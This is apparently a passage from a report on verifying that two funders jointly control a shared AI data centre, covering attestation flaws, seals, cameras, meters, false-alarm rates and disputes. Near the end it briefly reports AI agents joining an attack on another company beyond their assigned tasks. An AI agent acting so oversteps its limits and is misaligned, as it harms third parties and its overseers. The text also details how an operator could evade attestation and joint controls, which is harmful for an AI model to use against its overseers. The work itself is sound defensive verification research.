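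The team disclosed the attack in October 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes. A technician replacing a part in server 417 could easily have that much time.

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Two related attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected the 3rd generation. Intel considers all of these physical attacks outside the scope of its products' protections. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no microcode update could repair the memory encryption on current processors.

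AMD took the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to another report of a physical attack. But companies sometimes fix flaws even when they consider the attack "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a firmware flaw that also required physical access. Intel's weakness is in the chip, where a firmware update can't fix it, so the funders should expect affected servers to stay vulnerable for as long as they use them.

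Locking the hall may not be enough to protect some AMD processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An administrator in another country could, in principle, exploit flaws like these. The assessor should therefore record the processor generation of every server and ask the Vendor in writing which fixes are available and installed.

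### Which claims no longer follow

The results change what a pass can establish when the Operator has physical access to affected processors. They are not evidence that any particular operator has carried out such an attack.

Given these findings, B can conclude from a pass only that someone with the processor's signing key signed a report that B's virtual machine had started the agreed software on server 417. If the report is forged, B's key broker will send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and the Operator can copy B's model. A forged report can also let an unprotected machine receive jobs, despite the rule that only machines with a pass may receive them.

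Evidence about accelerators can fail too. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a different computer while running the work with no protection. CENSUS links the accelerator's evidence to the processor's report, but anyone with an extracted processor key could forge that report and therefore the link.

Secure boot is less vulnerable than attestation. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot only requires a device to stop anyone from replacing a public key, whereas attestation requires it to keep a private key secret. An accelerator locked with the funders' joint key will still refuse firmware they haven't signed, even if somebody has extracted the neighboring processor's key. But B will have difficulty establishing that the accelerator that reported the joint key is the one doing the work.

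An attacker can also keep using the key after the attack. A technician could extract it in March, close the server, and use it for months. An inspection in June might find nothing wrong with the server, and the copied key would still work afterward.

### Linking evidence to a building

B can refuse evidence from any processor that isn't in the hall, provided it knows which ones are. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes a simple way to do this:

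1. When a server arrives, the organisation responsible for it reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. The organisation signs a certificate for that identifier.
3. At every later check, the verifier carries out ordinary attestation and then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate.

On Intel machines, Sakurai's prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each check. A borrowed machine fails the check because its identifier has no certificate. A key extracted from a processor elsewhere also fails, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from.

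In the example facility, B's laboratory should sign the 1,000 certificates itself, since the Operator could sign one for a server in another building. Even then, the method doesn't fully protect B, because Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the Operator extracts the key from server 417's own processor, the identifier will match and the check will pass.

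Intel has a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The owner here is the company responsible for the machine, which may not be its firmware owner. The software is still new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announces the first version of a tool that extracts the machine's identifiers.

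In Intel's scheme, according to the Ritual engineer's post, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so a report signed with a key extracted earlier no longer matches the current statement. B's laboratory could reset 417 as soon as it came out of the crate and then sign a statement for the new identifier. This would guard against the use of keys stolen during shipping, but not keys stolen later.

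An alliance called Proof of Cloud takes a slower approach that may suit parties who distrust each other. Its members keep a joint registry of where each processor is located, and Sakurai reports that new entries need a majority vote. Human witnesses check the machines in person. With only two funders, a majority would require both votes, so neither could add a server that the other hadn't seen.

### A manufacturer that answers to one government

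None of these lists protects B from the chip maker. The maker could sign false evidence, as CENSUS concluded about Intel, or certify a false key for an identifier on B's list. Gloria Z considers this dependence on the makers' keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

But to use a false certificate, someone must also direct B's challenge to the false device instead of server 417, which normally requires control of the facility's network. The assessor should therefore record this as something the chip maker could do together with the Operator, unless the chip maker has its own remote access.

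A government might order the two to cooperate. The Ritual engineer's post discusses US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The post suggests that such a letter could force Intel or AMD to hand over key material, and that a second could force a cloud company to help use it. The author admits that the part about keys is speculative and gives no example. An order to forge evidence would also go beyond a demand for records. Still, B can't rule out legal pressure by examining certificates, and if Funder A is the government concerned, the assessor's report should include the possibility.

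Buying processors from makers in different countries would reduce B's dependence on any one government. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on hardware makers from a single country. B could also run the same job on processors from two makers and compare the results, and a difference would alert it to tampering. But the Ritual engineer points out that this makes B's model harder to keep secret, because every extra machine that holds the model is another place from which somebody could steal it.

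Accelerators are harder to diversify and examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Better chips or better-guarded buildings

Researchers disagree about how much verification should rely on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues think evidence from inside the chip has the greatest potential, because it gives the most detailed view of what the chip did and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they don't think today's chips could withstand a determined state. Suppliers may not be trustworthy, and leading AI chips still need thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper resistance. Insecure chips might have to be replaced, and nobody has fully worked out how to identify the code and models on a chip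 when its operator is trying to disguise them.

Ruiloba Portilla adds that manufacturers have an incentive to give up some security for speed, and can't patch hardware after making it. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report that Intel's server processors, for example, use weaker memory encryption than its older PC processors did, because Intel wanted to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

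*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) still proposes building on the chips, by extending today's patchwork of attestation to the whole data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Aarne sees a need for precise standards as well as research, since governments can't require or negotiate over something that nobody has defined. A standard would also suit the funders, because a contract could cite it. But the scheme would have to rely more on the cameras than it would if the chips could resist physical attack.

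Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. One of their ideas is a mutually trusted data centre, a facility that all parties consider secure enough to rerun parts of each other's work, though they call such infrastructure "a tall order". The funders might build a small one with 16 accelerators, which both inspect and guard. Suppose A's log shows a 40-hour training run that saved its progress every hour. The funders pick one hour at random, load the progress saved at its start, rerun that hour and compare the result with the next save. Small differences between runs are normal, but a close match is good evidence that the log is accurate.

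The funders could also do without a chip that both trust. An optical splitter, a simple part with no software, sends a copy of the light in a network cable down a second cable. With two splitters, each funder's recording device receives the same traffic, hashes it and stores the hashes. If the two records match, neither device has altered its record alone. If they differ, something is wrong, but the funders can't tell whose device is at fault. Guards are still necessary, because anyone who can lay another cable can bypass the splitters.

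| Approach | What both funders must trust | What exists now | What somebody still has to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the chips | The chips' design, manufacture and keys, and the people near them | Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing | Vetted designs in leading accelerators, and ways to check them |
| Attestation across the whole data centre | The chips, cameras and access records | Attestation for many separate parts | Protocols that connect the parts, and standards |
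| Mutually trusted data centre | A small cluster that both funders have secured | Inspections and ordinary guards | The cluster, and reliable tests for false logs |
| Separate recording devices | The splitters, the cabling and the guards; each funder also trusts its own device | Optical splitters | Suitable recorders, and ways to analyse the traffic |

Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial research progress, a capable state could circumvent both the chips and the external devices, so the methods in the lower rows aren't a finished alternative to the first row. They do have a practical advantage for two funders with 8,000 accelerators already in place, who could add guards, cameras and recorders to the existing building without replacing the accelerators. Rerunning jobs and recording traffic can show what ran, but not who could have run something else.

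### Seals, cameras, locks, taps and meters

The physical measures below can make up for some of the chips' weaknesses, and each gives information about different powers in the assessor's table.

**Seals.** Each funder puts its own numbered seal across the lid of server 417 and photographs it. A technician has to break both seals to replace a memory module, so a representative of each funder attends the repair. If 2% of the servers need opening each month, each funder has to send someone 20 times a month. A broken seal shows only that someone has opened the server, so the laboratory should treat the processor's key as stolen even if nothing else looks wrong.

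**Cameras.** Both funders receive the camera footage directly. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the cameras must reveal tampering and that inspectors have to check them on site. The 2025 attack takes about 15 minutes, so a gap of that length in the footage matters. After an unexplained gap, B's laboratory should withdraw its certificates for the servers in the aisle the camera covers. It can then inspect and reset each Intel machine and issue a new ownership statement.

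**Joint access.** A door with two locks, one for each funder, stops either from entering alone. Of the five measures, only this one directly changes an entry in the table, moving the power to admit people and parts from "alone" to "with the other funder". If the hall is in country A, A's police could still force the door. B would probably notice if its guard stopped answering, and could then stop releasing cryptographic keys.

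**Network taps.** Even if encryption hides the contents, a tap on the management network can reveal that someone sent 30 megabytes to 417's management controller at 02:10 on a night when no update was due. Taps between servers could help to check the scheduler's log, but they have to handle encryption and enormous amounts of data. B's tap would also receive A's confidential traffic, so it should pass on only hashes unless both funders agree to an audit. The funders could instead limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of accelerators, perhaps 128 in each, so that a group can answer users' requests but can't efficiently join a large training run.

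**Power meters.** The server meters described in the last section don't cover undeclared machines, so the funders also need a meter on every electrical circuit. At 700 watts each, 80 hidden accelerators would draw 56 kilowatts, only 1% of what the declared 8,000 draw when busy. That could easily be missed on the building's main meter but would be obvious on a circuit that is supposed to supply only lights.

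| Power | What physical measures can contribute |
|---|---|
| Approve firmware | Nothing directly |
| Install firmware | Taps show unexpected transfers; seals show that someone opened a server |
| Replace the approval keys | Taps show when someone contacted a device, but usually not which command they sent |
| Set reference values | Nothing directly |
| Decide which jobs run | Meters show unlogged work; taps show which servers were working together |
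| Admit people and parts | Locks restrict entry; cameras and seals show who came in and what they opened |

The two empty rows concern decisions that people can make outside the hall. A camera above server 417 won't show an official signing firmware in another city, so the assessor still depends on the key records and the verifier's policy for those rows.

The measures also give new power to whoever maintains the cameras, reads the meters and decides what counts as an unexplained gap. Baker and colleagues warn that verification equipment can expose secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. B gains very little if the Operator maintains all the equipment. But if B can shut down an aisle whenever its own camera fails, A may reasonably complain that B has a veto over A's work. The funders should therefore keep separate cameras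 and meters, and agree in advance how many hours each side has to explain a gap before any server loses its certificate.

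## Combining the evidence into a finding

By December, the funders have repaired most of the arrangement. They hold the accelerators' keys jointly, each runs its own verifier, the gate is in front of the scheduler, and the hall has two locks. But nobody has dealt with the management controllers, and the Operator still holds their locking key. The assessor can now fill in the table of six powers, with separate firmware rows for the two types of device.

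| Power | Funder A | Funder B | Operator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve firmware: accelerators | With B and the Vendor | With A and the Vendor | None | With A and B |
| Approve firmware: controllers | None | None | Alone | Alone, after a reset |
| Install firmware | None | None | Alone | None |
| Replace the approval keys: accelerators | With B | With A | None | None |
| Replace the approval keys: controllers | None | None | Alone | Alone, if it can reach the device |
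| Set reference values | With B | With A | None | Can only block |
| Decide which jobs run | With B | With A | Can block; alone on servers it withdraws | None |
| Admit people and parts | With B | With A | None | None |

### How sure the assessor can be

"Alone" is much easier to establish than "none". If the Operator replaces the key on a spare controller while the laboratory watches, that one demonstration is enough to establish "alone" for that controller model. "None" means that no route exists, and the assessor can only report that competent people looked for one and did not find it.

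In the next table, high confidence means that someone demonstrated the power on a machine. Moderate means that signed or physical evidence supports the entry under assumptions the assessor couldn't fully test. Low means that the assessor has little besides a party's own statement.

| Power | Evidence | Assumptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators: approve firmware, replace keys | Signed reports of the joint keys from all 8,000; on a spare, the Operator could not replace a key and the Vendor could not reset the device | Nobody has copied the funders' private keys; the chips enforce their own rules | Moderate for A, B and the Operator; low for the Vendor, which knows the chips best |
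| Controllers: approve firmware, replace keys | On a spare, the Operator replaced the key and started its own firmware; the Vendor says it can reset a controller | The spare has the same settings as the other controllers | High for the Operator; moderate for A and B; low for the Vendor |
| Install firmware | An update that the laboratory watched; the list of accounts on the management network | The list is complete | High for the Operator; moderate for the others |
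| Set reference values | Two separate lists; a server whose measurement was on only one of them received no jobs | Nobody can switch off the rule that requires two passes | Moderate for all four |
| Decide which jobs run | Signed settings, the gate's log and the meters; the Operator ran a test job on a withdrawn server | Every server and circuit has a meter | High for the Operator; moderate for the others |
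| Admit people and parts | Door records, both funders' cameras and the list of administrators | The guards report honestly, and there is no other way in | Moderate for all four |

The evidence column has to list the verifier as well as its result. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the manual for an open-source attestation tool, says that an attestation service's security depends heavily on how it is deployed. At the time of writing, the tool covered only a TPM's registers, the boot log and Linux's record of file measurements, so a pass does not cover the accelerators. Entries that rely on a processor's signature drop to low if the processor is vulnerable to the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 and nobody has watched the server.

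### How one power defeats a claim of joint control

The contract says the funders control the facility jointly. Under the IFRS Foundation's accounting standard, a party with joint control must be able to prevent any other party, or any group of them, from controlling the arrangement. To test the contract's claim against this standard, the assessor goes through the "alone" entries and asks what B could do about each.

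The funders had agreed that nobody may take remote control of more than five servers without both approvals. The controllers' own firmware enforces this limit. The Operator can therefore get round it as follows:

1. It replaces the approval key on 200 controllers.
2. It installs firmware without the limit.
3. It starts an ordinary operating system on the 200 servers and runs whatever it likes there, as long as the work doesn't need B's keys.

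B's verifier will report 200 failures, but the servers will keep running. Control of one item in the table has overridden control of jobs, and the funders' joint signature on accelerator firmware does not change that.

An "alone" entry isn't always this damaging. For example, the Operator installs accelerator firmware alone, but only from files that both funders and the Vendor have signed.

The words "any group" also cover A and the Operator acting together. Once the funders have repaired the controllers, these two still can't change accelerator firmware without B, but they can run A's work on servers that the Operator withdraws for repair. The gate allows up to 20 servers to be withdrawn at a time. B would then share in deciding which jobs run on 980 of the 1,000 servers, and the finding should give that number.

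### Two findings from the same evidence

Here is a finding that the evidence supports:

Between 1 and 5 December, all 8,000 accelerators on the custody list signed fresh challenges and reported the funders' joint keys. On spare devices, neither the Operator nor the Vendor could replace those keys. If nobody has copied the funders' private keys and the chips enforce their own rules, new accelerator firmware needs the approval of A, B and the Vendor (moderate confidence). However, the Operator can by itself change the firmware on the management controllers, and can use those controllers to run work without either funder (high confidence), so the funders do not jointly control the facility.

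The next finding starts from the same facts and claims too much:

All 1,000 servers passed attestation on 1 December, and the accelerators accept new firmware only with both funders' approval. These facts do not show that the Operator needs both funders to run anything on the servers, so they do not establish that the funders jointly control the facility.

The first two statements can both be true. The third extends a claim about one kind of firmware on one day to everything a server might run on every day. An official in B's capital who reads only the fourth statement would have no reason to ask about management controllers.

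Even the good finding depends on several statements all being true. Baker and colleagues say of their own scheme that no part of a verification system will work perfectly, so a conclusion of compliance holds only with some probability. The claim about accelerator firmware needs at least five things: the right machines, the joint keys in all of them, no copied private keys, no working override, and chips that enforce the rules. If the assessor is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the doubts are related, the chance can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, so confidence in the finding is probably best described as "moderate".

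### What one failed check is worth

Verifiers often produce false alarms, usually because of an update. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes how ordinary security patches change a machine's measurements, which monitoring systems then report as violations. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which unexpected operating-system updates caused false failures. At Google Cloud, most failures come from faulty software rollouts, and a rollout stops automatically when failures start to rise.

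Some assumed rates show what a single alarm means. Each of the 1,000 servers answers one check a day. A clean server fails 0.5% of the time, somebody tampers with 1 server-day in 10,000, and the check catches 90% of tampering. Over 100 days, the results would look like this on average:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total server-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No tampering | 500 | 99,490 | 99,990 |

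That is about five alarms a day, nearly all of them false. The probability that a given alarm indicates tampering is:

(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for a small office network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson thought staff would learn to ignore the alarms if more of them were false.

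His main conclusion also applies to the facility. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the 1.8% only to 2.0%, while cutting false failures from 0.5% to 0.05% would increase it to 15%. The funders should therefore pay for tidy updates before a more sensitive verifier.

The result also depends on the assumed rate of tampering, which nobody knows. If B has good reason to think somebody tampers with 1 server-day in 100, there is about a 65% chance that the same alarm indicates tampering. Clean results deserve similar caution. With the original rates, a server that passes has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having been altered, but this is mainly because tampering was assumed to be rare. The chance would be 1 in 10,000 even if the verifier detected nothing.

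Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that analysts should study false alarms as closely as real ones, and that nobody has validated the common belief that staff can safely skip trivial cases. He writes about network traffic, where false alarms can number hundreds of thousands an hour, but with only five a day, analysts can explain each one.

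Sorting the alarms by cause helps a great deal. If the laboratory can match 480 of the 500 false alarms to a known update, 20 remain unexplained. If 6 of the 9 real cases are also unexplained, an unexplained alarm has a 23% chance (6 in 26) of being real. The explained group still contains three real cases, perhaps because an attacker reinstalled an old version with a known flaw.

The laboratory should copy the evidence from a failed server before anyone repairs it. In a shared facility, an automatic reinstallation like Google's could erase the only trace of what someone did.

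### Repeated and simultaneous failures

Each independent failure multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.9 ÷ 0.005, or 180. After one failure, the probability of tampering is 1.8%. It rises to 76% after a second failure on the same server and to more than 99% after a third.

This calculation is often wrong, because the second failure may have the same innocent cause as the first. A server with a botched update will probably fail again the next day. If a clean server that failed yesterday has an 80% chance of failing today, the second failure multiplies the odds of tampering by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, and the probability rises from 1.8% to 2.0%, far below the 76% calculated above.

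The assessor can use the facility's own records to check which calculation is closer. If failures on clean servers were independent, only two or three of the 500 false alarms in 100 days would be followed by another on the same server the next day. If the log contains 180 such pairs, the assessor has to drop the assumption of independence.

Failures across many servers need the same care. When 40 servers fail on a morning when five failures are expected, chance is not a believable explanation, but the common cause could be a bad update or one person using a script to install altered firmware. Red Hat (2026) gives an innocent example. Updating a server's Secure Boot certificates changes one of the TPM registers that verifiers commonly check, so a whole fleet could start to fail on the day of the update. The laboratory can apply such an update to one spare server beforehand and record the new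 value. After the full update, finding that 999 servers have the predicted value and one does not is much more informative than seeing 1,000 failures.

Missing data can also stop attestation across a whole system. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) is an incident report from a company that rents out confidential virtual machines. Every such machine on one production system lost attestation for 201 minutes, following a log entry about missing certificate data. According to the timeline, the failure was detected 71 minutes after that entry, when a customer complained. An outage like this is weak evidence of tampering, but the verifiers know nothing about what happened during those three-plus hours, so the finding should record them as a gap.

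If A's and B's verifiers both read the same signed report from 417, they will usually be right or wrong together, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. Baker and colleagues get more independence by combining evidence from the chips with network taps, power measurements, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. If the report contains an unfamiliar measurement, a broken seal on 417 adds more evidence than another verifier would. But a repair could innocently explain both, because it breaks the seal and may change the measurement. The assessor should therefore read the repair record before treating them as independent evidence.

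### What reopens a finding

A finding describes the facility on certain dates. Some events should reopen the affected rows without waiting for the next annual review.

| Event | Rows to reopen | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Approve firmware; set reference values | Whether each new measurement matches the file that both funders approved |
| Key rotation | Replace the approval keys | The hashes of both owner keys, in fresh signed reports |
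| Repair | Admit people and parts; the firmware rows for the new part | Its serial number, and whose keys it accepts |
| New staff | Admit people and parts; decide which jobs run | The new accounts, and whether the old employee's still work |
| Emergency access | Decide which jobs run | The controller's settings after a restart |
| Change in a party's ownership | All | Which parties now answer to the same owner |
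| Newly published vulnerability | Every row that relies on the affected device | Which versions the servers run, and since when |

A change of ownership is easy to overlook because nothing changes in the data hall, and every key and signature stays the same. But if a state fund in A's country buys the Operator, A can do alone whatever the Operator could do alone, so the assessor has to merge their columns in the table.

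During an update, the old and new versions are both valid for a time. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a paper on running a private AI model for a customer, suggests a procedure for handling this as future work. Both parties separately approve a new list of the service's components, and the new instance gets its key only after it passes attestation. The parties then revoke the old instance's authorisation, coordinating this with requests still in progress. The funders could copy this procedure and set a date after which their verifiers reject the old firmware. Without a date, the Operator could keep some servers on a flawed version indefinitely, and they would still pass attestation.

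A newly discovered vulnerability can undermine old findings. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a flaw may cause a device to misreport its state, in which case months of passes may be worthless. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a tamper-resistant log that helps limit how many findings are affected. If someone compromises the service that records which signing key belongs to which TPM, the log shows which attestation records depended on that service. The assessor can then change those records from "pass" to "no evidence" and keep the rest.

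### Responding to an ambiguous result

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses in an appendix on ambiguous findings. They have states in mind, but the list also works for server 417, whose controller has failed two checks with a measurement nobody recognises.

The mildest response is to ask the Operator for an explanation. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for this, and the funders could have their engineers meet every month so that a question about server 417 doesn't seem like an accusation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can investigate more closely. For example, the laboratory might challenge 417 every hour and open ten other servers that the same technician repaired. The International Atomic Energy Agency sometimes responds to ambiguous results by recounting a nuclear site's entire inventory. This is slow and expensive, and the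 expense gives an operator a reason to keep good records.

The next steps are more intrusive checks, which reveal more of a party's data or let more people see it, and then a precautionary pause. The cost of a pause depends almost entirely on its size. At $2 an hour for each accelerator, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off the whole facility costs $384,000 a day, while switching off only server 417 costs $384. The funders would therefore lose little by quarantining one server on a 1.8% suspicion, but they should want far better evidence before they stop all 1,000. Since A would bear 60% of the loss, a general pause that B orders alone should probably end after a day or two unless an arbitrator extends it.

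The last response is a partial penalty, meant to deter a party from splitting one serious violation into many small, ambiguous ones. For example, the Operator might lose part of its fee in any quarter with too many unexplained failures. Some of these failures will be accidents, so the funders should base the threshold on the facility's record rather than assume it can be zero.

### Settling a dispute without exposing either funder's work

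Some of the gap in the monthly accounts comes from 25 servers that the Operator marked as broken for three weeks in June. B thinks the servers were running a job for A. A denies it but refuses to hand over its storage records, which would reveal the size and timing of a confidential project.

According to Baker and colleagues, a compliance test can give as little as a yes or a no. Even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm. The funders could settle their dispute with a test of that kind:

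1. They agree on one question, such as "Do A's storage records show any traffic with these 25 servers between 3 and 24 June?"
2. Engineers from both sides read the short program that will answer it, and record its hash.
3. A loads its records onto a computer with no network connection, in a room that both sides guard.
4. B checks the records' hash against the one it received in June, so A can't bring an edited copy.
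5. The program prints "yes" or "no". The laboratory signs the answer, and both sides watch A destroy the drive.

If the answer is "yes", the next question can be about dates. The funders should limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one item among a million. A "no" is less conclusive because it covers only traffic that the storage system recorded. A job that kept its results on the servers' own drives would not appear in those records.

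When a program can't answer the question, a person has to examine the records. Baker and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement, designed for whistleblower programmes, in which an employee reads the employer's declarations on a guarded computer while representatives of both sides sit where they can't see the screen. The outside party takes away only a hash. In this dispute, one of A's engineers could read the job records and answer the laboratory's questions about them, although B would have to accept that the engineer works for A.

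Physical inspection exposes fewer trade secrets if it stays narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anybody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. The two funders can choose the rack together. Each picks a secret number from 0 to 99, adds a long random string and sends the other a hash of the result. Then both reveal their numbers. If A picked 37 and B picked 58, the inspectors open rack 95. When the sum exceeds 99, they use its last two digits, with 00 for the hundredth rack. Neither funder can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

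A might refuse to take part. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may presume the worst when a party refuses. The funders should put such a clause in the contract before any dispute arises. B would then need to prove only that A refused the test, which is much easier than proving what 25 servers did in June.

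## What the evidence cannot show about an operator's intent

In December, the assessor found that the Operator can change the management controllers' firmware on its own. An official in B's capital might conclude that the Operator plans to take over the facility, perhaps to help A. To reach that conclusion, the official has to infer what the software will do from evidence of which software it is, that the Operator will use a power because it has it, and what purpose the Operator's actions serve. Each inference can be wrong even if all the technical evidence is accurate.

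### From the software to its behaviour

Suppose all 1,000 controllers report the hash of the agreed firmware, and this firmware gives full control to anyone who enters an overlong password. The developer may have forgotten to check the password's length, or may have left out the check on purpose so that an intelligence service could get in. The firmware file, its hash, its signature and its source code would be identical in both cases, so none of them can show whether the flaw was deliberate.

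A program's behaviour also depends on its data. The same training program, with the same hash, can produce a model that forecasts the weather or one that helps design weapons.

In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) considered this gap between a program's identity and its behaviour the most critical shortcoming of attestation. They proposed a trusted virtual machine that checks behaviour directly. It resembles the Java Virtual Machine, which runs programs written in portable code, rather than the virtual machines that a hypervisor creates. It can analyse that code before a program starts and monitor the program while it runs.

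A remote party sends this virtual machine a rule, often as a small checking program, and gets back a signed result. The researchers tried this on a simple file-sharing network, where attackers can send false messages that direct a flood of traffic to a victim's computer. Their checker examined each outgoing message to confirm that a computer announcing itself gave its own address and that any file it offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the checker.

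In the example facility, B could ask for a signed result showing that one of A's programs opened no network connection outside the building. B would learn more from this than from a hash, and A could update the program without asking B to approve a new hash. But B would still depend on hashes for the trusted virtual machine and everything beneath it. Haldar and colleagues also thought that programs compiled for a particular processor contain too little high-level information for this kind of analysis. This seriously limits its use for AI, because most AI work runs as compiled code on accelerators.

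Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, took a different approach. They worried that companies would use attestation to exclude Linux and other alternatives, much as Schoen's bank excluded a browser. In their scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration, S, and certifies that it has a property, P:

property certificate = the third party's signature on (S, P)

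The machine must then prove to the verifier that its TPM signed a configuration together with the verifier's nonce, that the third party certified that same configuration, and that the certified property is the one the verifier asked for. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it, in this case the machine's configuration.

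This could help the funders keep secrets from each other. If the laboratory certifies three hypervisor versions as keeping the funders' data apart, A can prove to B that it runs one of them without revealing which, so B can't look up the known flaws in A's version.

The certificate is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. Sadeghi and Stüble left open how to evaluate a property, and thought that determining one automatically was difficult or even impossible in practice. They also pointed out that a property depends on the machine's current security policy. A hypervisor that can keep two funders' data apart won't do so if an administrator has set it to share a disk between them.

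Both methods narrow the first gap, but neither shows what the operator intends. A job may make no outside connections because its user is honest, or because the user plans to carry the results out on a drive. No laboratory could certify that "the Operator won't use this server to help A", because an Operator that would help A and one that wouldn't can run exactly the same configuration.

### From having a power to using it

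Suppose two manufacturers each keep a vendor override active on a customer's accelerators. One does so to rescue customers who lose their keys, and the other because its government wants a way to take over the facility in a crisis. The accelerators send identical signed reports, and neither company has ever used the override.

Three years without any use of the override is hardly evidence of good intent, because a manufacturer waiting for the right moment would also leave a clean record. To use invented rates, suppose a manufacturer that keeps the override for emergencies has a 10% chance of using it in any year, while one that is saving it for a takeover has a 2% chance. Each quiet year then multiplies the odds of the hostile explanation by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. If B initially thought the hostile explanation had a 10% chance of being true, three quiet years would raise that to about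 13%.

Intentions can also change faster than hardware. A manufacturer with no hostile plan today may have a new owner next year or receive an order from its government, and the override will still be there.

The same uncertainty exists between states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines how one state's efforts to protect itself can make another less secure. Jervis argues that this problem is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Cooperation is hardest when neither condition holds. Similarly, B wants to withhold credentials from altered servers to protect its model, but A may see that as a power to shut down the facility.

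Jervis's second condition is useful for designing emergency powers. The controllers' locking key lets its holder repair a faulty controller but also install any firmware, so both an honest and a hostile Operator would want to keep it. The funders could instead offer a credential that can only reinstall the last version they both approved. This would cover many emergency repairs and be of little use in a takeover. If the Operator accepts, B has less need to guess the Operator's intent. If the Operator insists on the wider power, B has some reason for suspicion, though there could be a good technical explanation, such as that the last approved version might have caused the fault.

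### From an act to its purpose

At 02:10 on a Sunday, someone uses the Operator's credentials to load 200 management controllers with firmware that neither funder has seen. The Operator might be closing a security hole that attackers have begun to exploit, after failing to reach anyone at the funders' offices, or it might be trying to run A's work without B. The logs and measurements at 02:30 are the same in both cases.

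An Operator's later conduct may help show its intent. An Operator that acted in an emergency has good reason to report it promptly and hand over the source code. But a hostile Operator could finish its work, reinstall the agreed firmware and report an emergency just as promptly.

The Operator may not have intended the act. A credential identifies an account, which an intruder could have taken over with a stolen password. An employee might have broken the company's rules, for money or to avoid waking a manager. An AI agent that handles maintenance might have done something nobody asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that joined an attack on another company despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

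To make these cases easier to separate, the Operator should give every employee and every AI agent its own account. It should also record the hash of each agent's instructions when it issues them and send the hash to both funders. If an agent's instructions were to replace failed network cards but it rewrote controller firmware, the record is good evidence that the Operator didn't order the change. It doesn't rule out that someone at the Operator gave the agent broad permissions hoping it would rewrite the firmware.

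The contract can avoid part of this problem by making the Operator responsible for everything done with its credentials, whoever did it. B could then claim compensation without proving intent. B would still need to find out who used the credentials, because changing the passwords stops an intruder but not a dishonest Operator.

### When conduct is evidence of intent

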